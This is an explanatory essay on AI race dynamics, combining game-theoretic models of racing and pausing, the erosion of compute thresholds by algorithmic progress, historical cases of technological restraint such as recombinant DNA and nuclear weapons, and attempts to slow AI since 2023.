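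In a stag hunt, the outcome depends on trust. If Alder thinks Birch will slow with probability q, slowing is worth 3q to Alder, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q). Slowing is better if q is above 50%. If racing alone were worth 2.5 instead of 2, Alder would need to be about 67% sure that Birch would slow, and at 2.9 it would need to be about 91% sure.

### Which game AI resembles

People who think racing is always worthwhile point to the rewards of winning. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, quote the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which argued that stopping unilaterally would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

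Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the research organisation RAND, reduce the question to one comparison. A is the value to a country of getting AGI first, and B is the value of coming second. A careful country has a probability x of beating a hurried one, and c is the cost of the dangers that both countries face if either hurries. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

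(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is what a country expects to gain by hurrying while the other takes care. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 25%, the gain is 0.25 × 8, or 2. With c at 1, racing is always the better choice. With c at 3, the two countries are in a coordination game. A smaller gap between first and second place also reduces the temptation to hurry. If the winner shared enough of the benefits to make second place worth 7, hurrying would gain only 0.75, and mutual restraint would be stable even with c at 1.

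*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, bases the dividing line between a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt on the probability and severity of doom, meaning a takeover by an AI nobody can control. Suppose doom would be k times as bad as winning would be good. A developer that builds superintelligence alone wins 1 with probability 1 − p and loses k with probability p. This gamble beats a mutual pause, worth 0, only if p is below 1/(1 + k). The threshold is 10% if k is 9 and 1% if k is 99. If the risk were 5%, the ESPAI researchers' median for human extinction or a similar catastrophe, the race would be a stag hunt for anyone who thought doom would be more than 19 times as bad as winning would be good.

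This condition may be harder to meet than it sounds, because leaders may weigh the outcomes differently. A reader of the post pointed out that a leader might see superintelligence as a way to avoid dying of old age, which would make winning much more valuable. Both sides must also put the chance of doom above the threshold. If k is 9 and Birch thinks the chance of doom is only 1%, Birch will race whatever Alder does. Even if Alder thinks the chance is 20%, in this model it will race too once it expects Birch to.

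Alder's response depends on assuming, as the RAND model does, that two racers are no more dangerous than one. Roussel and colleagues drop this assumption. In their model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racing state wins, and pausing carries none. If two evenly matched states have everything to gain by winning and little doubt that superintelligence is possible, both race when losing control would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. If losing control would be more than about 8.9 times as bad, each pauses whatever the other does. Between those values, each pauses only if it trusts the other to pause.

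In an uneven race, the leader can choose to pause while the laggard races. Suppose the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both states behave alike, and losing control would be twice as bad as winning is good. The leader then pauses even if the laggard races. The laggard races because this raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which falling behind similarly pushed players towards unsafe choices.

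Oddly, a state in the model by Roussel and colleagues can pause and still win, so the model's "moratorium" is closer to very careful development than to stopping. Two of the seven people who wrote the paper also work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question how much a developer would gain by racing while its rival slows down. A small lead might not bring military dominance, and rivals could steal the leading model or sabotage the data centres that run it. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which a lone racer gets 4, then cut that to 3, equal to the payoff for mutual restraint, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. Racing is no longer strictly dominant, but it is still never the worse choice, because a developer loses nothing by racing if its rival slows and gains if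 its rival races. Their argument therefore needs a further claim, which they also defend, that cooperation brings benefits of its own. Katzke and Futerman (2024) go further, arguing that if superintelligence would be decisive enough to justify a race, the race would also be extremely dangerous, so the real obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust.

What an agreement would need depends on which game the rivals are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, if one side slows down, its rivals will race ahead unless the punishment is heavy enough to make racing not worthwhile. In a stag hunt, inspections that reassure each side may be enough. Nobody can measure p, k or the value of winning well enough to say which game the United States and China are playing. But in the models, rivalry alone doesn't create a prisoner's dilemma, so calling the race one assumes particular values for those numbers.

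### More rivals, and what they know about each other

The best-known model of an AI race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), has more than two competitors. Each of n teams has a random skill level between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety builds the first powerful AI. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winning team's safety level. Enmity, e, measures how much the teams mind losing. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

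If no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself, the probability of disaster is

1 − μ/(en)

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. With μ = 1, the formulas for this case and two others give these risks:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own skill | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
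| Every team's skill | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In this model, more teams make the race more dangerous because a team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins. With five teams, each has a one-in-five chance of winning, so it has less reason to be careful than it would with two. Merging companies or laboratories would therefore usually reduce the danger, though in some versions of the model where skill matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams make the race safer.

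Knowing more also tends to increase the risk, because a team that learns a rival is close behind has more reason to cut corners. This may not count against the inspections that a slowdown would need, because each team in this model chooses its safety level only once, so nobody can watch a rival and respond. Someone also always builds the AI, so the model can't show whether a pause would last. It is better evidence about how rivalry affects caution than about whether rivals could agree on a pace.

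The economists Fudenberg and Koh model two AI firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and whenever the leading firm's AI gets ahead of that research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the firms' strategies depend only on the current state of the race, the only stable outcome is for both to race when the risk is low and for both to pace themselves when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can be stable, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

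Suppose, as a made-up example, that racing would raise both firms' profits by 20% a year, and that safety research advances half as fast as AI could. If both firms kept to the speed of safety research, their profits would grow by about 10% a year. In the simplest version of the model, where the risk is constant, pacing is better for both firms only if racing carries more than about a 10% risk of disaster each year. The threshold is this high because the firms count a disaster only as lost profit. If they also cared about the harm to everyone else, pacing would be easier to sustain.

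Information has the opposite effect in this model. If firms can hide new capabilities for a time, one that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes pacing harder to sustain. This result is more relevant to an agreement on pace than the one from Armstrong and colleagues, because such an agreement depends on firms being able to react to cheating. Inspectors would therefore need to see the models firms use internally as well as those they sell.

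### What one developer achieves by stopping

Without an agreement, a developer could still stop on its own. Suppose the leader is three months ahead and stops for a year, while its nearest rival continues at the same pace. The world's best AI does not improve for three months, until the rival catches up and carries on. Each later advance then comes about three months later than it would have, and the leader is nine months behind when it starts work again.

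A pause delays transformative AI by the length of the pause or by the pausing developers' lead over the nearest developer that carries on, whichever is shorter. A pause therefore achieves more when several developers join it. For example, if the second, third and fourth developers are one, three and nine months behind the first, a pause by the first alone causes a delay of at most one month, while a pause by the first three can cause a delay of up to nine.

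| Who stops for a year | Delay to the frontier |
|---|---|
| The first | 1 month |
| The first two | 3 months |
| The first three | 9 months |
| All four | 12 months |

If the three leading companies were American and the fourth Chinese, an American law could delay the frontier by nine months without China's consent. A second pause would achieve nothing unless the American companies had regained the lead.

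Leads in the real industry are hard to measure, and they pass from one company to another. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a blogger's running collection of posts, traced in November 2026 which company had led the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI took the lead after its models began improving about twice as fast in 2024. Anthropic's models had a similar speed-up in late 2025 and have since overtaken OpenAI's. If both speed-ups came from training reasoning models, as nostalgebraist suggests, Anthropic was about a year behind OpenAI in getting the full benefit of the technique and still ended up ahead.

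Comparing public models can also misstate the gap between developers. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology report, Anthropic disclosed three unreleased models in December, the newest well ahead of its best public one. Suppose a leader's public models are three months ahead of a rival's, but the leader releases each model four months after finishing it, while the rival waits only one month. The leader's true lead is six months.

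The rival may also change its pace. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that followers can learn from a leader's models, for instance by training on their answers, so a rival might slow down without a leader to copy. It might instead speed up if the leader's customers and best researchers moved to it. In a stag hunt, a visible pause could also persuade the rival to stop, which would make the delay much longer than three months.

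### Why limits on computing power weaken

Rivals could agree to a slowdown more easily if they could verify each other's compliance, and chips are easier to track than new algorithms. Some rules therefore apply only above a set amount of training computation, such as 10²⁶ operations. But better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation, so the models they can train below a fixed limit become more capable each year.

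If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, a given capability needs 216 times less computation after three years (6 × 6 × 6 = 216). The last column is calculated assuming that one chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and that chips don't improve.

| Years from now | Operations needed for the same capability | Chips needed to train it in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | about 7,900 |
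| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | about 1,300 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | about 220 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | about 37 |

Inspectors could probably find a building with 7,900 specialised chips in it, but 37 would fit in one room.

Some frontier models already fall below a common threshold for training compute, 10²⁶ operations. On December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than that, and that some of those models had advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic had described 10²⁶ as a starting point when it backed California's AI safety law, SB 53, and has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ since June. If algorithms improve sixfold each year, that tenfold cut would offset only about 15 months of progress.

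In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user argued that the disclosure was bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, for example, would let developers publish better algorithms because inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to use them. The plan becomes dangerous if smaller, unwatched clusters can also use them. Another user replied that "most" still allows for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more than 10²⁶ operations. McCandlish also believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, so others may still need larger clusters to match it.

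The 216-fold figure may also exaggerate what a small group could do. Davidson explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In an invented example, one technique makes a large run four times as efficient but a small run only 1.1 times as efficient. If algorithms improved only threefold a year at the scale a small group could use, the computation needed would fall 27-fold in three years, and the group would need about 290 chips instead of 37.

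Limits on computation are more practical because most advanced chips depend on TSMC's factories and ASML's machines, so governments could track new chips from the start instead of searching for them later. Slowing progress at the frontier is also easier than preventing everyone from obtaining a fixed capability. Suppose developers would otherwise double their training computation each year while algorithms improved sixfold. Freezing computation would cut the growth of effective compute from twelvefold to sixfold a year, so three years of progress would take just over four years. The delay would be longer if researchers also needed more chips to discover better algorithms.

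Limits on computing power are therefore a fairly good way to detect and stop violations at the frontier for a few years, but a poor way to do so permanently. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly conclude that threats to sabotage large data centres could slow AI but probably not halt it for good. A rule could instead limit a property of the model itself. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its final stages of training. Developers couldn't use better algorithms to get around such a limit, but inspectors can't measure pretraining loss from outside as they can count chips.

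### Too early to know, too late to change

Waiting for proof that a technology is dangerous can make it harder to control. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma. Society could easily change a technology's course while it is new, but doesn't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people and industries depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

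AI fits this pattern, and the race models suggest that the dilemma is worse for AI than for most technologies. Governments and companies become willing to slow down as they come to believe the danger is large. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that shared risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation. But while evidence of danger accumulates, algorithms improve and chips spread, so a government might become willing to slow AI just as it loses the means to enforce a slowdown.

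Suppose two governments won't agree to a limit until AI causes a serious accident, which happens in three years. If they start designing inspections only then, they will have to look for clusters of 37 chips, or perhaps 290. If they start registering chips today, they will at least know where most of them are. Collingridge recommended this kind of preparation, in which governments choose options that are easy to reverse and keep others open, rather than trying to predict every harm. A register of chips costs little if the danger never appears, and governments can agree to one without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

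The dilemma is weaker if harms appear gradually. Small accidents with present models could make people willing to act while limits would still work, although developers racing each other might explain each accident away.

### Does believing in a race help to cause one?

In 2019, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told *The New York Times* that "technology happens because it is possible". This could mean that someone will eventually build whatever can be built, which is hard to disprove and of little use for predicting the next thirty years. If it means that nobody can change the schedule, it is probably false, since the leading developer can delay frontier progress by a few months even if it stops alone.

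The economist Daron Acemoglu argues that AI's direction is also open. Prospect's *AI's biggest secret* (2025) presents his case that companies are making four connected choices. They pursue AGI instead of tools that extend what people can do, automate existing work instead of creating new tasks for workers, and build huge general models instead of specialised ones. They also treat AI as a contest between countries, though it could be partly cooperative. Acemoglu attributes these choices to what the companies know how to sell and to an ideology that machines should surpass people. The mouse, hyperlinks and the internet came from a different tradition, which aimed to help people think.

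This is good evidence that AI's present direction results from decisions, many of which governments have the authority to influence through taxes and regulation. It is weaker evidence that one country could change course without a rival taking up the work it gave up. Acemoglu also wrote that general models had produced few useful business applications apart from coding. OpenAI and Anthropic now earn so much from these models that it would be much harder to persuade companies to abandon them.

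Katja Grace, who leads the ESPAI surveys, questions whether winning a race to build AI would benefit the winner. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), she argued that people who fear a catastrophic machine should at least consider trying to prevent anyone from building it, as well as trying to build a safer one first. The following year, she challenged the comparison with an arms race in *Time*. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026), she accepts that companies are going as fast as they can but denies that this is clearly in their own interest. She compares the race to one between cities to acquire a Trojan horse, in which the winner gets the soldiers hidden inside. If rivals came to see AI this way, they would not want to take the place of a developer that slowed down. The argument helps less with a rival that has heard the warning and does not believe it.

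Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a race can be self-fulfilling, because a country that races gives its opponent a reason to race. The stag hunt from the start of this section shows how this could happen. Suppose Birch thinks there is a 60% chance that Alder will slow down. Slowing is worth 1.8 to Birch and racing 1.6, so Birch slows. Then Alder's chief executive declares that nobody can stop the race, and Birch's estimate drops to 40%. Slowing is now worth 1.2 and racing 1.4, so Birch races, as the chief executive predicted. In the prisoner's dilemma, the declaration would make no difference, because Birch would have raced anyway.

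Whether talk of a race matters therefore depends on whether China would slow down if it expected the United States to do the same. The evidence conflicts. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite 2025 research that found little sign, in public statements or investment, that China was racing to AGI. Roussel and colleagues report that later that year the head of Alibaba announced a plan to develop superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. One company's plan doesn't show what the Chinese government would accept, and even a government that isn't racing might refuse to let foreigners inspect its data centres.

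## Technologies that were restrained and technologies that were not

Nobody can measure the payoffs in a model of an AI race, so these models can't show whether rivals would hold back. The history of earlier technologies provides rough evidence instead. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have gained a lot from a technology but didn't pursue it because it might harm others. Restraint has lasted for decades in some cases and months in others, and in one case a government secretly broke a treaty it had helped negotiate.

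### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how the first alarm arose. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Her instructor feared that the bacteria could spread a cancer-causing gene and urged Berg to stop the work, and Mertz gave up the experiment.

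On July 26, 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to suspend two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria antibiotic resistance that their species did not already have, and the other joined genes from animal viruses to bacterial DNA. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, all of them observed the moratorium. Seven months later, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed, though not unanimously, to resume work under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued those rules in July 1976. Congress never passed a law on the subject, but the NIH paid for most of the research and could withdraw the money.

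Commercial pressure was already building. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium. In 1977 a San Francisco laboratory that was racing to copy the insulin gene used materials the NIH had not yet certified, and kept studying the results for weeks after it discovered the breach. The rules covered natural genes, so the new company Genentech legally avoided them by building an artificial one. The artificial gene may also have been safer, because the rules were mainly meant to contain unknown fragments of animal and viral DNA.

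The NIH began to relax its rules on recombinant DNA experiments in late 1978. By 1995, most of these experiments were unregulated, and scientists had done millions of them without any documented harm to public health (Berg and Singer, 1995, *The recombinant DNA controversy*).

The biologists wanted time to find out whether the technology was dangerous, and had never meant to abandon it. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models this kind of restraint mathematically. Going slowly keeps open the option of stopping if bad news arrives, but people also learn about a technology by using it. The paper judges that a 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments now looks premature, because researchers have learned a lot from stronger systems, which have not caused significant harm. Judged with the same hindsight, Asilomar was premature too, since the feared microbes never appeared.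 Berg could not have known that in 1974, and finding out delayed biologists only briefly.

### Cloned and gene-edited babies

Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, but no birth of a cloned human has been confirmed. Heritable gene editing, which makes changes to an embryo's DNA that its descendants can inherit, was under a similar taboo until 2018. That year a Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited in the hope of protecting them from their father's HIV.

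Zou, Li and Tao (2025) describe the response in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*. Scientists in China and abroad condemned He Jiankui, and in December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China then prohibited the implantation of edited embryos. In a 2020 survey of 96 countries, 70 had clear policies against heritable editing and none allowed it. *Technology-responsive regulation for genome editing* finds that, with new technologies, governments often redesign their institutions only after a scandal, and China's reforms fit this pattern.

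The taboo has since weakened a little. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research moved heritable editing from "prohibited" to "currently not permitted". In May 2025 three gene-therapy organisations, including the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT), called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium on the practice (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). They repeated their position that November, after news reports of companies trying to normalise it (ISCT, *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, 2025). Journalists identified three startups that were considering heritable editing that year. One has closed, but its co-founder has started another. In September 2026, Stein's *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* reported that the new company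 hoped to show that the benefits outweigh the risks.

Few people have needed embryo editing so far. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) cites an estimate that fewer than a dozen American births a year are to couples who would pass a serious genetic disease to every embryo. Other couples at risk can have doctors screen their embryos and implant a healthy one. Some supporters of editing say openly that they want taller or more intelligent children. The market for that could be far larger, but experts doubt that editing would work for traits as complex as intelligence. If it did, the taboo would be much harder to maintain than it has been so far.

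### Nuclear weapons

After the discovery of nuclear fission in 1938, the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues to keep their findings secret, with limited success at best. The United States used two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945. The following year it proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have owned the raw materials and controlled all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent, according to one of the 43 works reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025). The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and by the mid-1980s the world had more than 60,000 warheads.

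Later agreements achieved more modest aims. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water. This reduced radioactive fallout, but the three countries continued to develop weapons by testing underground. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, was meant to stop more countries from getting the bomb. Governments have considered or started more than thirty nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. The treaty was not the only reason, because some governments gave up their programmes because of the cost or because an ally's weapons protected them.

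Hatz also reports an explanation of why the second treaty succeeded where the Baruch Plan had failed. By 1968 each superpower could destroy the other, and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. They were asking other countries to go without the bomb while they kept their own.

### Biological weapons

The United States ended its biological weapons programme in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. It has 188 member states, according to Imperiale and Casadevall's *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (2025). The treaty has no verification system, partly because biological weapons programmes are hard to identify.

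The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three official custodians, yet it secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them in supposedly civilian institutes. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992.

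Imperiale and Casadevall credit the Biological Weapons Convention with helping to keep people safe, noting no documented case of one state attacking another with a biological agent in the treaty's first fifty years. But the Soviet Union developed biological weapons despite the treaty and didn't attack anyone with them, so the lack of attacks is weak evidence that the treaty stopped countries from developing them. Germs are also slow, hard to aim, and capable of infecting the attacker's own troops, so a country with nuclear weapons gave up little by renouncing biological ones.

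### Nuclear power

No worldwide agreement limited nuclear power, but AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* describes how individual countries held it back through bans, such as Italy's, or costly regulation. It estimates that safety oversight made American plants ten times as expensive to build. At first, each doubling of capacity had cut the cost per kilowatt by a steady fraction, as has happened with solar panels. From around 1970, opposition and regulation reduced the number of new plants, which also slowed the technology's development because engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build plants cheaply and safely.

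AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* dates the main decisions against nuclear power. California's planned Bodega Bay plant was cancelled in 1964, well before the best-known accidents. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after Chernobyl, and Germany decided to close its plants in 2011, after Fukushima. Meanwhile, France built dozens of reactors.

AI Impacts has studied two other cases in detail. One is solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight and might be worth trillions of dollars a year by mid-century. The other is vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers, which might have made COVID-19 vaccines available more than a month sooner. Regulators had little reason to risk approving such trials, because people blame them for approving something that goes wrong but seldom for blocking something that would have gone well.

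### The conditions for restraint

The table compares the five cases with AI. The entries are rough judgements, especially those on value.

| | Recombinant DNA | Cloned or edited babies | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Nuclear power | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military or commercial value | High, but years away | Low, unless enhancement works | Very high | Doubtful for nuclear powers | High for a country, less for one company | Very high; OpenAI and Anthropic sell $100 billion a year |
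| Capable actors | Dozens of laboratories | Many laboratories and clinics | One country in 1945, nine now | Many countries | About thirty countries | A few companies, with others close behind |
| Ease of verification | Fair; one agency funded most work | Hard before a birth | Fair for tests and fuel plants | Very hard | Easy | Fair for big data centres, poor for algorithms |
| Visible harm beforehand | None | None | Two destroyed cities | Some wartime use | None at first, then major accidents | Some harm, no catastrophe |
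| Substitutes | Older laboratory methods | Embryo screening, donors, adoption | An ally's protection, for some | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Coal, gas, later renewables | Narrower AI, for some uses |
| Duration of restraint | Seven-month pause, then rules that eased from 1978 | Decades, with one known breach | None in the first race; limits on spread since 1970 | In force since 1975, with a major secret breach | Decades in some countries, none in France | No lasting pause |

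Visible harm does little to explain which technologies were restrained. Biologists paused before their work had hurt anyone, while the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki did not prevent a nuclear arms race. Having few actors isn't enough to ensure restraint either, since the first nuclear race had only two main competitors. Restraint has lasted longest where people gave up little or had another way to get what they wanted. Verification matters most when one side is tempted to cheat, as the Soviet Union was.

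### Where AI fits

AI most resembles the restrained technologies in its reliance on a few suppliers and large facilities. Governments could influence most frontier AI through the supply of chips, much as the NIH could influence most recombinant DNA research through its grants. AI Impacts expects the lessons of nuclear power to apply better to AI if powerful systems need large, easily tracked sites. Frontier training needs such sites for now, but better algorithms are reducing the number of chips a given capability requires.

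The comparison with nuclear materials is weaker once someone has trained a model. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) points out that fission requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, whereas AI models spread easily once their weights, the numbers that make up the model, become public. Inspectors can also recognise a half-built nuclear plant, but they may struggle to tell a data centre training a dangerous model from one updating a search engine.

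AI's commercial value is a further obstacle. In *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (2004), Berg, who had organised the moratorium, doubted that the same approach would work for newer disputes, many of which involve economic self-interest and ethical and religious conflicts. The biologists of 1974 agreed before an entrenched opposition could form. AI companies already have huge revenues, and thousands of researchers have built careers in the field. Taboos among scientists seem to work best in small, young fields, and even there they can be fragile. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research in 2006, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold within two years.

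Blocking sales would probably slow AI less than blocking construction slowed nuclear power. An energy company learns to build cheaper reactors mainly by building them, but an AI company can learn from models it uses only internally, as Anthropic already does in its research. A ban on selling new models would still reduce the income that pays for chips.

Restraint like that on nuclear power would also be too weak for AI if a single uncontrolled system could cause a worldwide disaster. Someone worried about radioactive waste can reasonably think that halving the number of reactors halves the problem, but an AI ban that covered every country except one would leave much of the danger in place. Incomplete coverage matters less to people mainly worried about job losses, since even a partial slowdown would give workers more time to adapt.

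### How little five cases can prove

The table has more conditions than cases, so several explanations fit it equally well. Restraint on heritable editing may have lasted because demand was small, because He Jiankui's imprisonment frightened other scientists, or because the technology was unreliable. There is no comparable case with a richer market or a more lenient court to help distinguish between these explanations.

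The choice of cases also affects estimates of how often people hold back from tempting technologies. Suppose people considered 100 such technologies, built 70 and held back from 30. If historians record 90% of those built but only 20% of the rest, their books will cover 63 technologies that were built and six that were not. Readers will think that people hold back about 9% of the time, when the true figure is 30%. AI Impacts has the opposite bias because it deliberately searches for cases of restraint. Its list can therefore show that restraint happens, but not how often.

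Some lists of restrained technologies also include cases where there was no restraint. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) says people have declined to pursue biological weapons "since approximately the 1940s", but the Soviet Union's secret expansion of its program took place entirely within that period. The same list includes genetic tests sold directly to American consumers, which were off the market only from 2013 to 2017 and so are a precedent for delaying AI by a few years rather than refusing it permanently.

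The hardest problem is telling restraint from a lack of demand. AI Impacts considers this the main reason to doubt its own cases. A country might save thousands of lives by replacing coal with nuclear power, but the company that builds the reactor can't charge for the cleaner air. A company that decides not to build one may therefore be turning down only a mediocre investment. AI companies can charge directly for much of what their models do, so they would give up more by stopping. Heritable editing may soon provide better evidence, because some companies now want to go ahead but are prevented by law.

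### Two readings of the record

Critics of the inevitability claim can point to feasible, valuable technologies that people limited anyway. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) adds that many observers at the time had considered some of the abandoned technologies inevitable, so the widespread feeling that AI can't be stopped is weak evidence that it can't. *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* (Eisikovits, 2024) gives the example of smartphones, which many people regarded as a fact of life until American school districts began banning them from classrooms. This example is better evidence of control over a technology's use than over its development, because phone makers kept releasing new models.

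The pessimistic reading is that strategic value makes restraint less likely. The United States and the Soviet Union each thought nuclear weapons might decide their survival, and neither held back until both had them. The Soviet Union still wanted biological weapons when it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, and it built them anyway. If the United States and China come to see advanced AI as decisive, these cases are closer precedents than Asilomar.

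The first nuclear race was partly a mistake. American scientists began building the bomb because they feared that Germany would get one first. Germany had given up on a full-scale effort in 1942, but the Americans confirmed this only in late 1944. By then the American project was so far advanced that nearly everyone carried on. The bomb's strategic value helped drive the race, but so did poor information about Germany and the momentum of a huge programme. Better information might have changed the decision to start building the bomb, but probably not the decision to carry on in late 1944.

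The record shows that people don't always build whatever they can. It doesn't refute the narrower claim that rival powers will build whatever they expect to be decisive, because none of the five cases shows two rivals giving up such a weapon before either had it. For AI, precedent therefore supports limits on particular uses, on the spread of the most dangerous systems and perhaps on speed more than it supports a permanent worldwide halt.

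Even limited agreements can take a long time. The biologists went from a public warning to national rules in two years, largely because one agency controlled the funding. The nuclear powers took 18 years from Hiroshima to a partial test ban and 23 to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Governments could take that long and still be in time if transformative AI is several decades away. But if the AI Futures Project is right to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, they would have to move faster than the biologists did, with far more money at stake.

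## Attempts to slow AI since 2023

Between March 2023 and December 2026, campaigners, company employees, chief executives, members of Congress and an intelligence agency all tried to slow some part of AI development. Each attempt tests the assumption that society can choose AI's pace, because it shows who could have acted, whether they did and what stopped them. None has produced a lasting pause among frontier developers, though a few did delay something. They fell short for different reasons.

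### An open letter and a ban on chip sales

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter. Its signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk. No leading developer announced a pause and no government imposed one. Musk launched an AI company, xAI, that July.

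The request was specific, but the signatories had no authority over the laboratories, and the governments that did have authority chose not to use it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause made little sense at the time because nobody could say what to do with it. Models could not yet act coherently as agents, so he compares research on their alignment (how reliably they behave as people intend) to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable objection to pausing to do research, but a weaker one to pausing to set up inspections and pass laws, which were still missing more than three years later.

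The United States has done more to restrict Chinese developers than its own. In October 2022 the Commerce Department barred companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips, and much of the equipment for making them, without a licence. It tightened the rules a year later. In December 2025 President Trump relaxed them, saying he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers.

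Chinese models have stayed close behind American ones. Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on December 3 China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model with public weights, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October, Epoch AI had put the gap between open and closed models in cybersecurity at six to seven months. American companies have stronger models that they have not released, so their lead may be longer. Neither figure measures how well the chip controls worked, because nobody knows how far behind Chinese developers would be if they could buy any chip.

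The controls satisfy two of the four conditions for choosing a pace, authority and (imperfectly) enforcement. But American officials wanted to hold back China, not AI as a whole, so American companies kept going as fast as they could. The controls could still help with a later slowdown by lengthening the American lead. Amodei supports three bills to restrain China: Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security (Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Stricter controls might, however, make China less willing to sign an agreement.

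### Employees ask for a way to slow down

By July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, had signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI development across all the leading companies, but they did not ask for a slowdown itself.

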